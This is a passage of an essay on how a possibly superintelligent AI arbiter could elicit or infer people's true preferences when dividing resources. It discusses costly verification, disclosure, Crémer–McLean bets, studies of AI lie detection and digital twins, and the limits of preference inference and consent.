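In 1979 Robert Townsend introduced a different model, in which someone can learn the truth for certain but has to pay for it. For example, the arbiter might hire an expert to spend a month with Ana. Checking a random fifth of all claims of boldness is enough to make honesty the better choice for Ana, if anyone caught lying gets nothing. Ben loses nothing when the arbiter checks him, since he passes.

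In *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) work out the best way to combine such checks with evidence the arbiter gets without checking. They consider a yes-or-no decision in which the person always wants a yes, and rule out payments. If the evidence is favourable enough, the arbiter says yes without checking. Otherwise it says no, but lets the person appeal, and checks every appeal.

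In their example, half of the defendants in a court are guilty, and an early investigation is right two thirds of the time. If the investigation suggests innocence, the court dismisses the case. If it suggests guilt, the guilty admit it, because a trial would expose them, and the innocent demand a trial and go free. Only a sixth of all defendants need a trial, but another sixth are guilty and go free because the investigation suggested they were innocent.

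The best rule works just as well if defendants know what the investigation found, so the court gains nothing by keeping the findings secret. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an arbiter to be open about its evidence, but the result holds only if the arbiter commits to its rule beforehand. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) studies checks on several people whose reports jointly determine a decision, which is closer to an arbiter's task. As Kattwinkel and Knoepfle summarise this line of work, the best rule is a weighted majority vote under which people would still be honest if they knew what everyone else had reported.

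### When silence gives people away

Some claims come with proof. For example, a principal might have a survey of their well, which they can show or hide but cannot forge. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that nearly everyone in this position may end up revealing their evidence. This argument is known as unravelling.

Suppose people's wells are worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 of the river, with equal numbers of each, and that they would have to close the wells if they settled. A better well means a better fallback and therefore a larger share. If nobody showed a survey, the arbiter would assume the average, 0.15. People with wells worth 0.2 or 0.3 would then gain by showing their surveys. The average among those who stayed silent would fall to 0.05, so people with wells worth 0.1 would show their surveys too. Only people without wells would stay silent, and the arbiter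 would correctly infer that they had none. Ana's imaginary well wouldn't help her, because she has no survey to show.

This fails if the arbiter can't tell whether a silent person has any proof. Suppose half the owners of each kind of well have lost their surveys. The silent group then includes some people with good wells, and its average well value settles at about 0.117. People who could prove that their well is worth 0.1 hide the survey, because silence makes their well look slightly better. People who have no well gain even more. An honest owner of the best well who has lost the survey falls short of their proper share by about 9 per cent of the river.

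Unravelling can also stop early if proof is expensive or reveals something embarrassing, since people then stay silent unless the extra share is worth it. It depends, too, on everyone knowing which answer would be worst for the person. If there is only a river to divide, the arbiter can assume that a silent person is as cautious as possible. If there is a river and a pasture, the arbiter can't easily tell whether a silent person is hiding a strong preference for the river or for the pasture. Proof of a preference is also much harder to produce than proof of a well.

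### Betting on a prediction

An arbiter can make people bet on a prediction even if it is too weak to prove that anyone lied. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea in 1988 for auctions in which one bidder's information helps predict what the others know.

Suppose half of all farmers are bold, like Ben, and half are cautious, like Ana. Before anyone reports, the arbiter privately predicts Ana's type from data about other farmers, which she can't influence. Its predictions are right 60 per cent of the time for both types. It then requires anyone who claims to be bold to take a bet. They win 0.26 if the prediction was "bold" and lose 0.39 if it was "cautious", in units of money where the whole river is worth 1.

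A bold person's average result: 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.39 = 0

Ana's average result if she lies: 0.4 × 0.26 − 0.6 × 0.39 = −0.13

On average, an honest bold person breaks even on the bet, while Ana loses as much as she would gain from the extra water. With slightly larger stakes, she is better off telling the truth. The arbiter never has to decide whether she lied, so it can't raise false alarms, which make honest people lose on average. Such bets can even overcome the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for the pump, because their theorem assumes that each person's value gives no information about the other's.

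The weaker the prediction, the larger the bets must be. If the prediction is right only 51 per cent of the time, a person who claims to be bold must stand to win or lose more than three times the value of the river. Many principals couldn't pay this, and cautious people would dislike even a fair bet that large. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle note that the schemes may need unlimited payments, although bets remain useful when payments are limited. Without any payments, an arbiter in their model gains nothing from keeping its prediction private. They also cite a result that in voting, even without money, correlated beliefs allow honest rules that are not dictatorships.

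The bets also depend on what people believe about the arbiter. If Ana thinks her history makes her look bold, and puts the chance of a "bold" prediction at 60 per cent, the bet looks fair to her and she will lie. Zvika Neeman pointed out in 2004 that the full scheme works only if a person's beliefs about the prediction reveal their preferences. Ana might have a bolder sister with the same history who expects the same prediction. No bet could then separate the two, since any bet the sister would accept would look just as good to Ana.

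### How well AI systems detect lies

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 models that classified statements as true or false using only the words. The models averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical models, and accuracy fell by up to 4.7 percentage points when models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover the newest systems.

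An accuracy of 74 per cent could be enough to deter Ana if the arbiter flagged only the most suspicious reports. If the suspicion scores of honest and dishonest reports follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector this accurate could catch 37 per cent of lies while flagging 5 per cent of honest reports, or 23 per cent while flagging 2 per cent. The catch rates needed to deter her are 22 and 20 per cent respectively, so both settings would work.

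But a detector probably would not be this accurate at judging what people want. About 42 per cent of the reports in the review studied fake reviews, and only 12 per cent used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models on 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and students' denials that they had cheated in a trivia game. The models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people are. Giving them passages from the leading theories of deception did not improve their accuracy.

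Without those passages, the models recognised 43.8 per cent of lies but also called 37.9 per cent of true statements lies. With that many false alarms, an arbiter would have to catch 49 per cent of lies to deter Ana, so she would still gain by lying. Honesty would be worth 0.36 to her, much less than the 0.5 she would get from a coin toss for the whole river. If the bell curves apply here too, being more selective wouldn't help, because the arbiter could deter her only by flagging about three quarters of honest reports.

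The statements most like reports to an arbiter were people's true and false opinions of their friends, and accuracy on these was between 50 and 54 per cent in every condition. Two of the four models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An arbiter could also ask follow-up questions and compare Ana's answers with her records. But the liars in these tests hadn't studied the detector, and a principal with a copy of the arbiter could keep rewriting a false report until it passed.

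### How well AI systems predict preferences

An arbiter could instead predict what Ana wants and compare the prediction with her report. Researchers have tested something similar with digital twins, which are language models given a person's answers to a long survey and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. The twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) did fairly well on tasks left out of the information they were given. Their accuracy was 88 per cent of people's own consistency when answering the same questions again later.

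In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran 19 new studies with people from the same group. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's real answer, with 1 for a perfect match. The twins did only slightly better than a model given no information about the person, and no better than one given only 14 facts such as age, income and political party.

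Later work has found modest improvements. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) reorganised each person's answers into a profile of their background, how they decide and what they value. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selected the answers most relevant to one task about product prices.

| Test | Sample | Accuracy | Comparison | Did people try to mislead? |
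|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loconte and colleagues | 97 datasets | 74.4% | 50% by guessing | Yes, in the false statements |
| Markowitz and Levine | 700 statements | 54.6% | 50% by guessing | Yes, in the false statements |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Over 2,000 people, 17 tasks | 71.7% | About 82% for people repeating their own answers | No |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 people, 164 outcomes | 0.748 | 0.746 from demographics, 0.734 from no personal data, 0.629 at random | No |
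| Ye and colleagues | 100 people, 17 tasks | 1.2 to 1.3 points higher | The full survey transcript | No |
| *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* | One pricing task, two rounds | 0.62 and 0.63 | 0.57 and 0.56 from the full transcript | No |

These predictions are too weak to serve as lie detectors by themselves, because an arbiter that treated every mismatch on the pricing task as a lie would flag nearly four in ten honest answers. They might still be good enough for bets. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.20 between the twins' answers and the real ones. With two equally common types, that corresponds to being right 60 per cent of the time, as in the example with Ana. But demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.145, so the predictions depend heavily on what is typical of a person's group. An honest person who differs from their group would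 tend to lose the bet.

The twin studies used ordinary survey respondents, who had no settlement at stake, and built the twins from their answers. If Ana had expected an arbiter to use the survey and had pretended to be bold throughout its 500 questions, her twin's answers would probably have matched her lie.

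## Whether complete inference would end the problem

A superintelligent arbiter might be much harder to fool than a digital twin. It could compare Ana's answers with everything else she has said and done, and perhaps with activity in her brain. The hope that such an arbiter would put an end to misreporting rests on a short argument:

- Misreporting pays only if it moves the arbiter's estimate of a principal's preferences or fallback away from the truth.
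- A superintelligent arbiter's estimate would follow the truth whatever the principals said or did.
- Misreporting to a superintelligent arbiter would therefore not pay.

The claim about when misreporting helps is close to true by definition, because a lie that doesn't change the arbiter's estimate normally doesn't change the settlement. The exception is an arbiter that honours people's decisions even when they conflict with its estimate of what those people want, as a doctor accepts a patient's refusal of treatment. If Ana announces that she won't take less than half the river, and the arbiter respects this, she gains without deceiving it. The bigger doubt is whether the estimate would always be accurate.

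### Why reading people would help

In *Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong suggests preventing lies by finding out what the other side really values, from "their code, their history, their reactions". AI safety researchers discussing tools for coordination have also said that mind-reading technology would break the assumptions of the impossibility theorems. Those theorems apply to rules that rely on what people choose to reveal. If the arbiter already knows what everyone wants, nobody has private information, and it doesn't need their reports.

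With complete inference, the arbiter would give Ana a third of the river even if she claimed linear utility. It could also arrange every worthwhile sale of the pump without a subsidy, and nobody would have to trust it to leave good deals unmade.

Even a weak reading of people's preferences might be enough to stop misreporting. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009), ten people decided, while in a brain scanner, whether to report honestly how much a shared project was worth to them. The project was worth either 0 to 2 dollars or 8 to 10 dollars to each member of a group, and cost 5 dollars per member. The group built it if the reported values added up to more than the total cost. A program guessed from each scan whether the person's value was high or low, and anyone whose report disagreed with the guess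 paid a higher tax.

With these taxes, honesty is a dominant strategy if the program is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Krajbich and colleagues told participants that the program had been right 60 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment. People with high values were honest in 99.5 per cent of cases, and people with low values in 96.5 per cent. The groups achieved 93 per cent of the benefit possible with full information. The best comparable scheme without brain data would in theory have achieved 23 per cent.

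But the program was right only 56 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 4 points, so its accuracy was hard to distinguish from guessing. Participants got no feedback during the experiment and believed it was right about 64 per cent of the time. They were honest because they trusted the scanner, and they might have stopped if they had learned how it performed. The program's task was also easier than finding out how much a farmer wants a dam. The experimenters had assigned the values and shown them on a screen, so the program only had to detect whether someone had just seen a high or a low number. Krajbich and colleagues also warn that the method might fail if people could interfere with the technology, although people in their scheme expected to earn more when it was accurate.

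Inference might even improve on honest reports. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared what an AI could learn from people's choices with what it could learn from their written instructions. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the instructions did, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. An arbiter that inferred preferences could therefore help people who are bad at describing what they want, as well as stopping those who lie.

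### Preferences and mistakes

To get from what Ana does to what she wants, the arbiter has to know which of her choices are mistakes. Suppose it has watched her choose among gambles all her life, each with a chance p of winning an amount x and otherwise nothing. If she has square-root utility and reasons well, she always picks the gamble with the highest value of

p × √x

Now imagine a woman with linear utility who misjudges chances. She treats every chance p as if it were p², so that a coin toss feels to her like one chance in four. She always picks the gamble with the highest value of

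p² × x

This is the square of the other formula, so the two women always make the same choice. But one is cautious, and the Nash solution gives her a third of the river. The other is bold and bad at judging odds, and it gives her half.

More complicated gambles could distinguish these two women, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the general problem remains even if an observer knows what someone would do in every situation. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ana's whole life is consistent even with wanting as little water as possible, if she always does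 the opposite of what would serve that aim.

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the same facts by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the theory, and show that preferring the simplest theory doesn't help here. Reversing both Ana's wants and her planner turns a sensible account of her into its exact opposite, and adds almost nothing to the program. Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, such as one where she wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. A realistic account has to include how strong each of her biases is, and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that a realistic account needs this detail, and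 their results assume a reasonable programming language.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an even more favourable case, with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. He thinks working out what the person wants would still be a wide-open problem, and that progress in cognitive science might only show that the question wasn't well defined.

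Ruling out mistakes would not be enough either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates an older result that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of wants, beliefs and patience. Researchers can infer someone's beliefs if they already know what the person wants, as with a player who is serving to win a game, but an arbiter has to find out both. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function even when beliefs and patience are known. For example, if Ana got an extra reward on entering some situation and, on leaving it, lost the same amount, plus enough to make up for the delay, she would make the same choices as before.

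People still manage to judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. Designers could give an arbiter the same assumptions, which would easily rule out the idea that Ana hates water. The assumptions would be less help in deciding whether she is cautious or misjudges odds, because people disagree about how to gamble rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants gave different answers to a famous puzzle of this kind, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

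This uncertainty lets Ana lie in a new way. She can admit that she has always chosen cautiously, but claim that she was overestimating the danger and wants the arbiter to correct for that. If the arbiter relies on people to say which of their choices were mistakes, her past choices may not disprove this claim. If it doesn't, its designers have to decide when caution counts as a mistake, and Ana and Ben have reason to lobby them in opposite directions.

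### Brain scans and source code

Brain data could settle some of these cases. If Ana's brain represents a coin toss as one chance in four, she probably misjudges odds. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that activity in several brain regions correlated with how people ranked four kinds of goods. However, *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression* found that activity in two of those regions did not predict whom people chose at a speed-dating event, although their own ratings did.

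Researchers also have to learn what a brain signal means by comparing it with something else. Krajbich and colleagues could compare it with the values they had assigned. For preferences that nobody assigned, researchers would have to use people's choices or reports, which may contain the mistakes and lies the scan was supposed to detect. A superintelligence might understand the brain well enough to do without such comparisons, but it would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as mistakes.

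An AI principal seems easier to understand, because the arbiter could copy its code, run it in any situation and inspect every step. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) used behaviour alone to infer which of 36 profiles a language-model agent had. It identified the agents' motivations 98 to 100 per cent of the time, but the whole profile only 34 per cent of the time, because their belief systems were much harder to infer. For example, an agent might help another because it is generous, expects a favour in return, or is building a coalition.

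Looking inside an agent can help separate its beliefs from its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) evaluates an agent's behaviour against the agent's own beliefs about its surroundings. An agent that goes the wrong way because it is mistaken about its surroundings may still be pursuing its goal competently.

But an AI system's code has no part labelled "preferences". According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), several accounts of a system's beliefs and goals may predict its behaviour equally well, and there may be no fact about which is correct. This matters less if all the plausible accounts lead to the same settlement. There is also some reason for optimism, because an arbiter might find goals useful for predicting what AI systems will do. Similarly, anyone who knows which net a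 hockey team is attacking can predict what it will do when the teams change ends. The worry remains for principals whose preferences are less clear.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

The arbiter may sometimes find no preference to read. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic thinks people often form their preferences while answering the question. He likens this to a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," while two other umpires say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

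His main evidence comes from gambles, including a study he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. One pair of bets was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

People choosing between the bets picked each about equally often. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the riskier one, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer one. This is probably because naming a price makes people think about the amounts of money, while choosing makes them think about the chances. In another study that Slovic describes, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners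 instead of money.

An arbiter that asked people to choose would therefore find many of them cautious, but it would find the same people bold if it asked them for prices. In the river example, this is the difference between getting a third of the water and getting half. A superintelligence could predict Ana's answer to either question, but it could not learn from those predictions which answer to use. Ana would have no private information about which to use either.

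The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results and ended up confirming them. Later experiments made the reversals disappear by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Perhaps the participants discovered what they had wanted all along, or perhaps they only learned to be consistent. Either way, many preferences are more stable than these, such as Ana's preference for more water over less, which stays the same however she is asked.

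Where her preferences are not firm, she can settle them in her own favour. Suppose she has never thought about how she would feel about losing a tenth of her water in return for a larger pasture. When the arbiter asks, she can adopt whichever view will help her and sincerely hold it. She has then cultivated a preference in a moment instead of over years. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain. They describe elicitation, or asking people what they want, as "itself an intervention in preference formation".

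The person asking can influence the answer too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could get people to express preferences in a way that better fits the model an AI uses to learn from them. This could make the AI's inferences more accurate, but an arbiter's designers could also use such influence to favour one side.

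An arbiter could leave some gaps in people's preferences open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing people to choose between things they cannot compare can make a rational person look irrational. According to *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an acceptable action may be available even when someone's preferences are not fully specified. In the choice between plans for the valley, the compromise has the highest total whenever Ana values it at more than 0.6. If her feelings about it are unsettled between 0.65 and 0.8, the arbiter can pick it without asking her to decide. The arbiter can't do this with the river, because if Ana's exponent is unsettled between 0.5 and 1, every share from a third to a half is correct for some value in that range.

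### Advisers as capable as the arbiter

A superintelligence could probably tell when an unaided human was lying. But if someone can build a superintelligent arbiter, the principals may be able to get equally capable advisers. Such an adviser could test reports on a model of the arbiter, tell Ana how to behave in the years before the arbitration, and help her keep her records consistent.

It isn't clear whether the arbiter or Ana's adviser would win such a contest. The arbiter can check Ana's story against bank records, satellite pictures and what her neighbours say, and her story has to fit all of it. Her adviser has her full cooperation and only has to find one false story that fits the evidence as well as the truth does. But the adviser has to know what she really wants to give good advice, so the arbiter might demand to see its files. Ana could then tell her adviser only part of what she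 wants, or choose one that keeps no files.

The result could be worse than having no inference at all if only some principals have such advisers. When both have linear utility and rely on reports, the risk of incompatible claims limits how far Ana dares to overstate her fallback. Now suppose the arbiter reads Ben perfectly and finds that his fallback is zero, but Ana's adviser can make any claim of hers look true. If Ana knows Ben's fallback too, she can claim one worth 0.9 of the river without any risk that the claims will clash. Her share is then

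(1 + 0.9 − 0)/2 = 0.95

The arbiter has removed the uncertainty that protected Ben. Complete inference would be fair only if it worked equally well on everyone, including the principals with the most to spend on defeating it.

### What a perfect reading leaves open

Even if the arbiter overcomes all of these problems and reads everyone perfectly, Ana can still cultivate a preference or dig a real well, since both change the facts the arbiter reads.

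A utilitarian arbiter would also still need a common scale for comparing people's utilities. In the choice between plans for the valley, the result depends on how much weight Ben's numbers get compared with Ana's:

| Weight on Ben's utilities | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Arbiter picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | A, Ana's favourite |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | C, the compromise |
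| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | B, Ben's favourite |

No choice Ana or Ben would ever make shows which weight is correct. If the strength of feelings is comparable between people, an arbiter with perfect insight might be able to measure it. But a stronger signal in Ana's brain could mean that she wants something more than Ben does, or only that her brain produces stronger signals. There may be no correct weight, in which case someone has to choose one. Ana would then lobby for a weight below 0.75, where her favourite plan wins, and Ben for one above 1.75.

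If the arbiter scales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which looks neutral, Ana can still exploit the scaling without lying. She could propose a fifth plan, E, which is worthless to her and terrible for Ben, as far below D for him as B is above it. Ben's scale must then run from E to B, so the differences between the other plans on it shrink by half. Plan A now scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the compromise scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, so the arbiter picks A, even though nobody wanted E. The arbiter could exclude such plans, but then the principals would argue over which plans are serious enough to include.

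A Nash arbiter needs no common scale, but somebody still has to choose the Nash solution over other rules. With honest reports, Ana gets a quarter of the river under the scaled utilitarian sum, a third under the Nash solution, 38 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and half under a fixed equal split, so she and Ben rank the four rules in opposite orders. Krajbich and colleagues note that many fair ways of sharing a project's cost remain even when everyone's value for it is known. In the dam example, Ana could pay anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for each unit, and neither would be worse off than without the dam.

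Better inference could make the argument over rules more intense. Principals who know what the arbiter will find can work out what each rule would give them. They might agree more easily on a rule for many future disputes, before they know which side they will be on, but a capable adviser could predict their side too. Lobbying for a favorable rule is not misreporting, and people are used to arguing openly about constitutions and voting systems. But it moves part of the conflict from the settlement to the design of the arbiter.

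### Consent to being read

Complete inference also requires people to let the arbiter read their minds. Armstrong suggests refusing to trade with those who don't make their preferences easy to discover, or offering them only trades they can't exploit by lying. If Ana gets no water unless she agrees to be read, her consent means little. If the arbiter instead offers an equal split whenever someone refuses, she will refuse, because that gets her half the river, and a reading would get her only a third.

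The arbiter could treat Ana's refusal as a sign of caution, by the same reasoning that exposed people who would not show a survey of their well. But some people would refuse for other reasons. If Ben refused because he wanted to keep his thoughts private, and the arbiter therefore assumed he was as cautious as Ana, he would get half the river instead of two thirds.

People have good reasons to refuse. A full reading of Ana would include what she thinks of her neighbours and what her sister told her in confidence, and her sister may not have agreed to disclose it. Anyone who got hold of the results could use them against Ana in later negotiations. The scheme tested by Krajbich and colleagues is designed so that everyone expects to gain by taking part, but the calculation counts only money, not how people feel about being scanned.

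Scanning fewer people would reduce the intrusion. According to Caltech, Antonio Rangel, one of Krajbich's co-authors, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote on it. Most people would then not be scanned, but they would also have no say in the decision.

Someone who loses out in the settlement also needs a way to check it. In a negotiation, Ana can reject an offer without explaining herself. But if the arbiter tells her that she is cautious and gives her a third of the river, she can only reply that it has misunderstood her, which is also what she would say if she were lying. She might also be sincere but wrong. Ellis and Huang found that people often misjudged whether their choices or their written instructions represented them better, and picked the less accurate method.

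The arbiter could seal its predictions of Ana's choices in advance and let her compare them with what she does. This would test whether it can predict her, but not whether it has correctly separated her preferences from her mistakes, because a cautious Ana and an Ana who misjudges odds would make the same choices among simple gambles. A second arbiter could repeat the inference, but it might make the same errors if developers had built both in the same way.

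Ana would also want to check the arbiter's reading of Ben, since her share depends on it, but she couldn't do this without seeing into his mind. The arbiter could delete everything after the settlement to protect their privacy, but this would destroy the evidence for an appeal. Or it could let each of them reject the settlement. This would protect Ana against a wrong reading, but she could also threaten to reject the settlement to get more water. A perfect arbiter would know whether she was bluffing, but Ben would have to trust the arbiter on this.

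The table sets out when each kind of manipulation can pay, assuming in the last column that complete inference is possible.

| Kind of manipulation | Reports only | Fallible inference | Complete inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting preferences or a fallback | Pays under the usual rules | Pays if the risk of punishment is small enough | Does not pay |
| Staged behaviour | Has no effect | Pays if the settlement is worth more than the conduct costs | Does not pay |
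| Calling one's own choices mistakes | Pays if the arbiter accepts it | Pays if the arbiter accepts it | Pays only if the arbiter defers to people about their mistakes |
| Settling an unformed preference in one's own favour | Pays, but lying works too | Pays | Pays if the arbiter counts the new preference |
| Cultivated preference | Pays, but lying is easier | Can pay more than lying | Pays |
| Real well or real threat | Pays, but inventing one is easier | Pays | Pays, unless the rule disregards it |
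| Lobbying over the common scale | Pays if the rule adds up utilities | Pays if the rule adds up utilities | Pays if the rule adds up utilities |
| Lobbying over the settlement rule | Pays | Pays | Pays |
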